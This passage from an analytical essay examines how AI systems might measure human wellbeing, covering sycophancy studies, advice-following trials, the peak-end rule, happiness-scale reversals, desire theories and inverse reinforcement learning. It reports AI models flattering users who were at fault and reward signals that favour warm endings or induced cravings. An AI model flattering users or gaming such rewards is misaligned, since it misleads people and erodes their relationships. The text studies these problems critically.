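*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison missing from the Claude data. The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. Across a range of requests for advice, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models took the author's side in 51% of them.

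Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such support. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in all three were randomly assigned to receive endorsing or critical replies. The table gives the effect of the endorsing replies, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

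| Effect of endorsement compared with criticism | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

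People rated higher the replies that made them less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the source of those replies more, and often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

Neither obvious remedy helped. The endorsing replies were no less persuasive in a neutral tone than in a warm one. Participants thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

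The experiments measured intentions on the day, so they cannot show whether anyone lost a friend. They also compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame. Some of those 800 people may have been in the right, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising would not have helped them. This objection applies less to the imagined quarrels, where other people had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

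The result is worrying for a machine that learns from ratings, even if we don't know who was right. Users in the live chats rated the endorsing chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality, and they would have done so whether or not they had behaved well. The man who walked out of the wedding dinner would probably rate "you did what you had to" above "call your brother", and his brother doesn't get to rate either answer.

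### Advice that people follow

A developer might reply that a rating is only a first impression, and that advice should be judged by whether people find it good enough to act on. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this in a trial with 2,302 people representative of the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

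Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had. The control group, who discussed hobbies, also received suggestions, and 59.5% of them said they had followed them.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as depression, anxiety and mood, into a single wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies was very small. A version of the chatbot with access to people's personal details did a little better than one without, but no better than the control.

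Three quarters of people followed the advice. On a five-point scale of how much better it had made them feel, they gave ratings about one point higher than those who did not follow it, and their wellbeing scores also improved more. But people in the control group who followed advice about their hobbies reported the same benefits, so these results do not show that the advice succeeded. Acting on almost any suggestion may lift people's spirits. People who act on suggestions may also have already been about to improve, or they may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

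The trial may understate the benefits of the chatbot's advice. Everyone talked to an AI, so the zero difference does not mean that the advice was useless compared with no conversation at all, and a single session may be too little to change someone's life. The trial may also understate the risks, because few participants were in crisis and a filter, which ordinary chatbots may not have, blocked any harmful advice before it reached them. Still, the trial establishes that people's willingness to follow advice is poor evidence that the advice is doing them good.

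Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a model every day for five days. Each person's model had either memory of earlier sessions, a summary of a survey the person had filled in, or no information about them. Repeated use affected how useful, competent and close the model seemed more than tailored replies did. As in the month-long trial of warmer and colder models, first-day ratings would have been a poor guide to later ones.

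### Remembered pain and experienced pain

Asking people about a whole episode after it ends should solve part of this problem, because by then they know how things turned out. But they have to answer from memory.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which most people found distinctly less painful but still painful. When participants were then allowed to choose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the long one.

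The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and some more. Suppose the pain is eight out of ten for the first minute of both trials, then falls steadily to six over the long trial's extra half-minute. Adding it up second by second gives 480 units for the short trial and 690 for the long one. But people seem to judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. If they average the two, the short trial scores eight and the long one seven.

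Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled the research on the peak-end rule and found a large and robust effect, stronger than the effect of an experience's length. In a study of remembered wellbeing, Back (2025) found that the influence of peaks and ends depended on whether people judged a period as a whole or answered a more specific question. A designer who wants to know how a month went can therefore reduce the distortion somewhat by choosing the question carefully.

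The finding raises an awkward question, which the philosopher John Broome asks in *More pain or less?* (1996): should doctors prolong a painful procedure if a milder ending would make the patient judge it less bad? *Memories of Colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a trial of such an ending with 682 patients. For about half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes, which was uncomfortable but milder than what had come before. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did, and were slightly more likely to come back for another.

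Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that results like Kahneman's pose no serious ethical dilemma. For a hedonist, at least, the question is whether the benefits outweigh the added pain. Three more uncomfortable minutes may be worthwhile if a milder memory spares the patient years of dread, or brings them back for a test that finds a cancer early. Otherwise, the doctor has only added pain. The patient's rating of the procedure doesn't settle the matter, since it goes up either way. Doctors debate such practices openly, and *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) revisited the ethics of this one. But an automatic system that learned from patients' ratings would adopt the practice without anyone deciding that it should.

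Chatbots can have the same incentive. RLVER's reward depends only on the simulated user's final mood, so an hour of conversation that made no progress but ended with a warm goodbye would get the same reward as ten useful minutes that left the user in the same mood.

### Ratings of a whole life

A machine could instead aim at people's satisfaction with their lives, since ratings of answers may come too early and ratings of episodes may depend too much on endings. Many national surveys measure life satisfaction with a single question, such as "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life these days?", answered from 0 to 10. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, asks people how far they agree with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". Each answer scores one to seven points, so totals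 run from 5 to 35.

These questions have an advantage over the other proxies because they would let the woman nursing her dying father say that her life was going well, even if she enjoyed few of its hours. The philosopher L. W. Sumner built a theory of wellbeing on such judgments, in which a person's life goes well if they are satisfied with it, provided they know the relevant facts and judge by standards that are really their own. A survey cannot check either condition, and the deceived wife does not know the relevant facts.

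Life satisfaction is also a very weak training signal, because one conversation rarely changes a life much. Answers on the 0–10 scale typically have a standard deviation of about two points. With that spread, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant raises the average by a tenth of a point, and about 630,000 in each to detect a rise of a hundredth of a point. A company with a billion users could compare two versions of a chatbot this way, but it could not use this method to grade individual answers.

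### People get used to things

Because of the hedonic treadmill, even a large change in someone's life can fail to show up in these surveys. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 22 lottery winners how happy they were. On a scale from zero to five, the winners averaged 4.0, hardly more than the 3.8 of a comparison group. People paralysed in accidents averaged 3.0, still above the middle of the scale.

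The study was small and surveyed each person only once. Later studies that followed the same people for years found that people adapted less to some misfortunes. In *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007), Richard Lucas used German and British household surveys and found that people's life satisfaction dropped when they became disabled and recovered little afterwards.

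When scores recover, they can do so for two reasons. A man who rated his life at seven before he lost the use of his legs may rate it at seven again three years later because he has found new work and new pleasures. Or his score may have recovered mostly because he has changed what he means by seven, from "about what I hoped for" to "about as good as I can expect now". A machine given only the two ratings would infer in both cases that he had lost nothing, and might put no value on a treatment that would let him walk.

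Asking him to compare his life with how it was before the accident would help somewhat, though that brings back the problem of memory.

### What a seven is worth

The other difficulty is that averaging the answers treats every step on the scale as equal. A person who answers eight is presumably more satisfied than when they answered seven, but the step from seven to eight may not be as large as the step from three to four.

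This can change which of two groups comes out happier. Suppose a survey offers three answers, and researchers count "not too happy" as 1, "pretty happy" as 2 and "very happy" as 3:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if "very happy" counts as 3 | Average if "very happy" counts as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Town B | 30% | 35% | 35% | 2.05 | 2.40 |

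Town A is ahead if the steps are equal, but Town B is ahead if the step up to "very happy" is twice as large as the one below it. The survey answers don't show which assumption is right.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang took this argument much further in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Researchers often assume that happiness within each group follows a bell curve and use the survey answers to estimate its mean μ and standard deviation σ. Call a person's position on that curve x. Since the answers give only an order, the true amount of happiness might just as well be exp(cx), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale, and a larger c stretches it more. The average of exp(cx) in a group is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), so it depends on the spread as well as the mean. If Group A has the higher mean and Group B the wider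 spread, B overtakes A once

c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

If A has the wider spread instead, stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect. A is sure to stay ahead under this kind of stretching only if the two spreads are exactly equal. Bond and Lang applied the method to nine well-known areas of happiness research, including whether people in richer countries are happier, and reversed the standard result in every one.

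How worrying a reversal is depends on how much stretching it takes. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for Group A and 1.1 for Group B. If A's mean is higher by 0.1, a c of about 0.95 is enough for a reversal. Each step up the curve then makes a person about 2.6 times as happy, which is a lot but not absurd. If A's mean is higher by 0.5, c has to be about 4.8, and each step would make a person more than 100 times as happy.

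Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik make this reply in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020). They argue that reversals require people to use the answer scale very unevenly, and that the available evidence suggests they use it fairly evenly. For almost all the standard influences on life satisfaction they examined in German data, a reversal was either impossible or implausible. Some of the evidence for even use comes from things that researchers can measure independently. When Andrew Oswald asked people how tall they felt and compared their answers with their measured heights, the relationship was close to a straight line. Happiness may not work like height, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people's answers are wildly uneven.

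Comparing medians avoids the problem, because stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. But it ignores how the least happy people are doing, and they may be the ones an AI system harms.

The reply is convincing for large differences but much less so for small ones. The effects of AI on wellbeing have so far measured as tiny, and a system that helps some users and harms others will widen the spread of their scores. If their average then rises by a few hundredths of a point, a modest change in the value assigned to each step on the scale could turn the gain into a loss.

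## Why getting what one prefers is not the same as doing well

Preferences avoid the problem of unequal steps on a satisfaction scale, at least for one person at a time, because a preference only ranks one option above another. Suppose a machine had learned a person's preferences perfectly, including those the person had never acted on or put into words. There is a simple argument that it would then know what was good for that person:

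1. People prefer what is better for them.
2. Fulfilling a preference benefits the person who has it.
3. So people's wellbeing consists in the fulfilment of their preferences.

Fulfilment has the same meaning here as in desire theories: what the person prefers actually happens, even if they never find out.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion is too strong, because the two premises, if true, show only that preferences and wellbeing go together, not that they are the same thing. The best-selling dishes in a good restaurant may also be the tastiest, but selling well doesn't make them tasty. The weaker conclusion would be enough for a machine, since anything that always goes together with wellbeing is a perfect proxy for it, but both premises have exceptions.

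### People who prefer what is worse for them

False beliefs are the simplest reason why people sometimes prefer what is worse for them. A woman with a chest infection who thinks antibiotics are poison may prefer a herbal tea that does nothing for her. A defender of preferences can point out that she wants to get well far more than she wants the tea, so her preferences as a whole still favour the antibiotics. This is a good reply whenever someone is mistaken about how to get what they want.

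Addiction is harder to explain this way, because a smoker may know exactly what smoking does. Each evening he prefers having a cigarette to going without, but he would also prefer not to have that preference. If the machine follows whichever preference is stronger at the time, it will give him the cigarette.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen described an exception he called commitment, in which a person knowingly chooses an option that will be worse for them than another they could have had. Commitment involves neither ignorance nor craving. It also differs from sympathy, in which other people's troubles make someone feel worse, so that helping them is also a relief.

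Sen illustrated the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second boy asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. But his annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness while still wanting the large one. A machine that inferred what was good for him from such choices would keep giving him small apples, even if he wanted large ones.

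*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes a similar problem. A woman, Norma, has some money to divide and splits it equally because she feels responsible for the outcome. She would prefer someone else to give her all of it. But she would still feel responsible if she passed the decision to a person who was certain to do that, so she would make the decision herself and split the money equally. A planner who relied on her choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split was best for her. Even a machine with perfect knowledge of her sense of responsibility and her wish for the money would need a rule for telling which of them concerned her own good.

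### Preferences that adapt to poor options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which shrink or shift to fit poor or restricted options. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so going without them leaves no preference unfulfilled. But it doesn't realise that its opinion of them changed because they were out of reach. Elster contrasted such cases with people who deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have, as the Stoics recommended.

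Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum found the same pattern among people living in severe deprivation. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier. He thought that they had come to expect very little. (The survey recorded how people saw their health, not what they preferred, but low expectations can affect both.)

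In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in southern India whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Afterwards they were much less content, and they campaigned for clean water and electricity. A machine that counted unfulfilled preferences might classify the programme as harmful to them.

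A defender of preferences could say that these women always wanted to be healthy and only lacked information, like the woman with the chest infection. That is plausible in the case of clean water, but less so for a woman who knows all about schools and wages, grew up believing they are for men, and doesn't want them. More facts may not change her mind. Anyone who thinks an education would be good for her must appeal to something other than her preferences.

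This kind of judgement can easily become condescending, because people who put up with very little have often not adapted their preferences to it. A woman may stay with a violent husband because she has nowhere else to go, even though she badly wants to leave. A machine with perfect information about her preferences could distinguish her case from adaptation, since she would rank a safe flat of her own far above staying.

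Adaptation can also be healthy. A man who realises at 25 that he will never play professional football may come to love coaching children, and few people would say he is deceiving himself. His preferences have shifted to fit his options, much as the fox's did, so the shift alone doesn't show that something has gone wrong.

### A survey of choices and expected happiness

Cases like these show that preferences and wellbeing can diverge, but not how often they do. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compared people's choices with their happiness, one candidate for what wellbeing is, in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults chosen to represent the US population, and 633 students at Cornell University.

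The researchers wrote 13 imaginary choices, though no participant faced them all. One was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows six hours of sleep. For each choice they faced, most participants said which option they would take and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with their lives. The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average.

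The table shows how the answers differed in six of the choices. The students could also answer that they expected no difference in happiness, and their percentages exclude those who did.

| Option they would choose | Option they expected to make them happier | Gave these answers | Gave the opposite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pay, less sleep | Less pay, more sleep | 12% of patients, 7% of the national sample, 23% of students | 1% in each group |
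| More pay, in a city where they know nobody | Less pay, in a city where many friends live | 14% of patients | 2% |
| Boring internship that helps their career | Fascinating internship that doesn't | 35% of students | 3% |
| Highly selective but isolated college | Slightly less renowned college in a lively city | 22% of students | 3% |
| Driving on to a concert | Stopping to report a driver who hit a parked car | 12% of patients | 7% |
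| A free slice of apple | A free slice of orange | 2% of students | 3% |

If people had simply been careless, their mistakes should have gone in both directions about equally often, as they did with the fruit. But most of the other gaps went mainly in one direction. In all seven choices between money and something else, such as sleep, friends or free time, people favoured money more when saying what they would choose than when saying what would make them happier.

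The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives. Even after allowing for expected happiness, they were more likely to choose an option if they thought it would give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor. It accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41%. For the internships, however, adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%. In general, expected happiness predicted choices least well in the decisions that students considered important.

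When students were asked about any choices that went against their expected happiness, only 7% said these were mistakes and 23% thought they would regret them. Weakness of will does not explain the pattern either. In 28% of cases, people said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose the other, as a smoker might. When Benjamin and colleagues excluded these cases, purpose, family and other factors still helped to predict what people chose.

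Asking the same person both questions may have encouraged them to give different answers. Averaged over the choices that allow a comparison, the share of people picking an option differed between the two questions by 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each, so most of the difference remained. A more serious limitation is that everything in the survey is imaginary, so people had to predict what they would choose and how they would feel, and they may have been wrong about both.

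The disagreements mean different things under different theories of wellbeing. A hedonist would conclude that, in about one case in six, people prefer something they expect to be worse for them. A desire theorist would say that people want other things besides happiness and are better off for getting them. At least one such preference is hard to dismiss as an error. In a small follow-up, the researchers asked students to compare a world in which women had gained greater political and economic freedom with one in which they had not. Significantly more students chose the freer world while expecting to be happier in the other one than did the reverse.

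### The stranger on the train

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) gives a famous counterexample to the other premise, that fulfilling a preference benefits the person who has it. Someone on a train meets a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The two never meet again. The stranger recovers long after the other person has forgotten the conversation, and that person never hears of it.

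The stranger's recovery fulfils the traveller's desire, and there was nothing wrong with the desire. It did not come from false beliefs, addiction or deprivation. Yet it is hard to believe that the recovery made the traveller's own life go better.

A machine that adds up benefits would go wrong if it assumed that every fulfilled wish benefits the person who has it. Suppose two patients need the same operation and only one can have it. One is a popular singer, and a million fans want her to recover. The other has no family and few friends. The machine would count a million extra benefits from saving the singer, even if none of the fans would ever learn what happened.

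Counting a fulfilled preference only if the person finds out about it solves the problem of the stranger, but it also implies that the deceived wife loses nothing through her husband's affair. Desire theories would then agree with hedonism in a case where many people find them more convincing than hedonism.

### Three repairs

Parfit discusses a version of the theory, the Success Theory, that counts only desires about a person's own life. It excludes the traveller's wish, which is about someone else, but includes the wife's wish for a faithful husband, because that concerns her own marriage.

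It is often unclear which desires are about a person's own life. Parfit imagines an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them and he never hears of it, the Success Theory implies that his own life is no worse. But suppose he had tried hard to be a good father, and his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them. The theory then implies that he is worse off, even if he never finds out, because he has failed at something he was trying to do with his life.

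Heathwood objects in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that counting only preferences about one's own life leaves out too much. Many people care as much about their team winning as about most events in their own lives, and a victory seems good for them. But a match is no more part of a fan's life than the stranger's illness is part of the traveller's. Heathwood concludes that the problem still has no generally accepted solution.

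Another version of the theory deals with ignorance by counting only informed preferences. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes these from ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. An idealised version of an accountant, who knew exactly what it was like to be a concert pianist, a nun and a deep-sea diver, might have little in common with the real accountant. The philosopher Don Loeb argued that such a person would be so different that it is hard to see why her wishes should matter, even her wishes for the accountant.

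Fumagalli therefore defends a more modest requirement, that people have accurate information about their options and are reasonably consistent. Researchers can often work out such preferences from imperfect choices. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, researchers can set those preferences aside and use the person's consistent choices. Experiments show that people often want to correct this kind of inconsistency once they notice it. How much information is enough may depend on the person and the decision.

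Counting only informed preferences works well for the woman with the chest infection, but it doesn't help with the stranger, because more facts about the illness would probably strengthen the traveller's sympathy. Nor does it help with commitment, since the boy who would take the small apple knows exactly how big both apples are. Fumagalli replies that most cases are not like these, and that every theory of wellbeing has some disputed cases. This reply is reasonable when an economist wants to compare two pension schemes, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that wellbeing simply is the fulfilment of informed preferences, because a definition should also fit unusual cases.

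A third repair, which Heathwood proposes in other work, is to count only desires that involve genuine attraction to their object. In the broad sense of "desire", people want to do whatever they are disposed to do, including answering dull emails. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with a theory on which desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it. They find it conceivable that someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure. Requiring genuine attraction would exclude the polite boy's choice of the small apple, and probably the smoker's twentieth cigarette. But the traveller may be genuinely attracted to the idea of the stranger's recovery, so this repair must be combined with another. It also makes a machine's task harder, because people can do the same thing from duty or from attraction.

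### Adding up desires

Even a theory that counted the right desires would need a way to combine them. Parfit imagines someone being offered an addictive drug. A person who takes it will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and supplies will never run out. Most people would refuse, and would regret the addiction if someone forced it on them.

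Suppose the morning desire has a strength of ten, and the person's wish not to be an addict has a strength of two each day. If wellbeing is the strength of fulfilled desires minus the strength of unfulfilled ones, the drug adds eight units a day, or 2,920 a year. A machine trying to increase this sum would have good reason to create strong cravings it could easily meet. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems could become very effective at satisfying wants they had helped create.

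A rule that ignores every desire a person would rather not have would exclude an addict's craving, but Parfit shows that it excludes too much. A woman in terrible pain wants the pain to stop, and she would rather not have that desire, because without it she would not be suffering. Under this rule, her pain would not be bad for her. Parfit prefers to count only global desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole, such as the wish not to be an addict. This would still exclude the addict's desire for this morning's dose.

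Heathwood defends measuring wellbeing by adding up satisfied desires. He doubts that someone could strongly want the drug in Parfit's example, go on wanting it while getting it, and feel no pleasure at all. If the drug is pleasant and harmless, he argues, it resembles a morning coffee, and the wish to be free of it resembles the guilt of someone whose strict upbringing taught them to disapprove of innocent pleasures. This comparison is persuasive for a pleasant drug, but the evidence that wanting can occur without liking makes Parfit's case easier to believe than Heathwood suggests.

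When preferences might change, it is also unclear which ones to count. Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to them. A pill will gradually make them want all of it and stop missing their old life. They would end up with more of what they wanted than by staying. The offer is terrible by their present preferences, but those can be a poor guide too, since a man with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine might love it. Heathwood thinks that accepting the billionaire's offer would be better for him, but that he would still refuse.

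### A good that leaves a person cold

Desire theories remain popular despite these difficulties. The best reason is that something doesn't seem to be good for a person who has no interest in it at all. Imagine a machine that works from an objective list and gives a man friends, knowledge and a distinguished career. He has no interest in any of them, and would still have none if he knew all the facts and thought clearly. It seems strange to tell him that his life is going wonderfully. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in "Facts and Values" (1986) that a person's good cannot be something that would never engage them.

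Depression is a difficulty for the view that doing well means getting what one prefers. A woman with severe depression may feel nothing when her friends visit, yet the visits still seem good for her. A desire theorist can reply that she would care about her friends if she were well. That seems right, but it makes what is good for her depend on preferences she doesn't now have, and someone must decide which of her possible states of mind should count.

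The argument also proves less than desire theorists need. It suggests that nothing is good for people unless they can care about it, but not that everything they care about is good for them. Parfit considers combining the theories, so that a life goes well when a person strongly wants things that are worth wanting. This would explain both the indifferent man and the contented fox. But a machine would then need to know what is worth wanting, and it could not learn that from a list of preferences.

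### Preferences as evidence

A doctor can use a high temperature as a sign of infection without believing that the infection is the high temperature. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) treats preferences in a similar way. It rejects the view that wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences, but argues that economists can still use what people are willing to pay as evidence of what benefits them, provided that the people are concerned with their own interests, well informed, and reasonably good judges of what serves those interests.

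This position explains the earlier cases simply. The traveller's wish isn't about the traveller's interests, so it isn't evidence of what benefits the traveller. The polite boy's choice is misleading for the same reason. The woman who refuses antibiotics is badly informed, and the fox has become a bad judge of grapes. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, adds that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that aren't good evidence of what benefits people.

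Fumagalli objects that people often fail to meet all the conditions, which Hausman accepts, and that one seems to need a theory of wellbeing to find out whether someone's preferences are reliable evidence of it. Hausman answers that people already know enough to begin with, for example that health and enjoyment are generally good for them. Similarly, people could tell hot water from cold long before anyone had a theory of heat. Hausman's answer is fair for ordinary decisions, but it doesn't help where theories of wellbeing disagree, as they do about the deceived wife.

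Suppose a retired bus driver asks an AI assistant to put most of her savings into her nephew's restaurant. Before treating her request as evidence of what is good for her, the assistant would have to check several things:

| What to check | How her request could mislead |
|---|---|
| Is she choosing for her own sake? | She expects to lose the money but feels that she owes it to her nephew |
| Does she have the facts right? | She believes that she can take the money out whenever she likes |
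| Is she a good judge of such choices? | She has never had to live without savings and underestimates how much she would worry |
| Does she endorse the preference? | She can never say no to her nephew and wishes she could |
| Has it adapted to poor options? | She gave up on travelling years ago, when she couldn't afford it, and sees no other use for the money |
| Did the assistant help to create it? | It has spent weeks telling her how exciting the restaurant sounds |

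Hausman and McPherson's conditions cover the first three rows, and the others follow from the cases of addiction, adaptation and induced wants. Knowing exactly how she ranks her options would not let the assistant answer most of these questions. It could be certain that she prefers investing to saving without knowing whether she wants to invest for herself or her nephew, or what she believes about getting the money back. It would also need to know her reasons, her beliefs and something of her history.

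A person's judgement is the hardest thing for an AI assistant to check. The assistant could look at how her earlier decisions turned out, but it would need a measure of how well they turned out for her. It can't use her preferences, since it is trying to establish whether they are reliable. It would have to use her moods, her health or her satisfaction with her life, each of which can mislead in a different way.

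If her request fails one of these checks, that doesn't mean the assistant should refuse it. She may understand the risk and still want to help her nephew, and it is her money. The assistant can respect that choice without recording it as a gain in her wellbeing.

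## Why behaviour does not settle what a person values

The assistant advising the retired bus driver had her exact ranking of the options but still needed her reasons. A real machine would not start with that ranking and would have to infer what she values from what she does and says. No amount of this evidence can single out one answer without further assumptions. This is called an identifiability problem.

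Ng and Russell describe a mild form of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that these always include the function that gives zero to everything. That function fits the woman who walks to work through the park, because if nothing mattered to her, the park would be as good as the main road or not going to work at all.

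Their rule of thumb favours reward functions that put her route well ahead of the alternatives, so it excludes the zero function. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how she ranks the options. More data can reduce the rest. A machine that has watched her only in June can't tell whether she likes the leaves or the quiet, but it may find out by watching which route she takes in winter, when the branches are bare.

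All of this assumes that she chooses well. If she might be making a mistake, the problem becomes much harder.

### Values and the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of two things. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person values. The other is a planner p, the process, biases included, that turns those values into behaviour. Write π for the behaviour, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Then:

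p(R) = π

The machine can observe only the person's behaviour, π. This is like knowing only that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to work out the first one.

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the machine already knows π completely, so it can predict everything the person will ever do. They then prove that any reward function fits this behaviour perfectly, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π.

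Nobody thinks people work like that, but behaviour alone can't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. The result also matters in practice, because whatever the machine does, it can't rule out falling short of what the person values by at least half the largest possible amount.

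### One evening, several explanations

A man comes home from work and watches television instead of practising the piano. In this example, television is worth 0 to him. Practice is worth −4 now, because of the effort, and +6 later, because of the pleasure of playing well, so it is worth +2 overall. The machine's only data is that he chose television.

| Assumed planner | How it leads to television | What the machine concludes about practice |
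|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | It picks whichever option is worth more | Worth less than television, so the later benefit must be below 4 |
| Short-sighted | It halves future benefits, so practice seems to be worth −4 + 3 = −1 | Could be worth anything below +4, since any later benefit below 8 leads to the same choice |
| Perverse | It always picks the worse option | Worth more than television |
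| Indifferent | It picks television whatever he values | Could be worth anything |

Two machines could both correctly predict how a man spends his evening but help him in opposite ways. One that assumes he is fully rational might delete the practice reminders from his phone, while one that assumes he is short-sighted might add more.

Most systems assume instead that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The formula that RLHF uses to turn comparisons into scores makes this assumption. If the man watches television on 27 evenings out of 30, the formula gives television a much higher score than the piano and treats his three evenings at the piano as mistakes. The formula copes well with random mistakes because they tend to cancel out over a month, but he makes the same mistake almost every night.

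Watching him in other situations helps somewhat. Suppose that in January he can sign up for practice sessions in March. If he halves the value of everything in the future, costs included, a session seems to be worth −2 + 3 = +1, and he signs up. In March, each session seems to be worth −1 again, and he stays on the sofa. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes the same reversal with money. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they sometimes take the $100 immediately.

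A fully rational man who cared only about the piano and the television would not sign up for piano lessons and then stay at home, so his behaviour counts against the explanation that he is such a man. But the machine can always keep its assumption about how he makes decisions if it changes the values it attributes to him. He may be fully rational, enjoy signing up for things and never have cared about the piano.

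### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this principle does not rule out a planner that produces the man's exact behaviour whatever he values, even though such a planner looks contrived.

They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. They then consider three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour but explain nothing:

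| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Produces the person's actual behaviour, whatever the rewards | Zero for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | One for whatever the person actually does, zero for anything else |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one for whatever the person actually does, zero for anything else |

The proof that these pairs are simple goes roughly as follows:

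1. Take the simplest pair of any kind that produces the person's behaviour. Suppose its program is a million characters long.
2. Add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces a complete description of the behaviour.
3. Add another short instruction that turns this description into a degenerate pair, such as "always do this, and value nothing".
4. Each degenerate pair therefore needs only slightly more than a million characters, which makes it almost as simple as the simplest pair there is.

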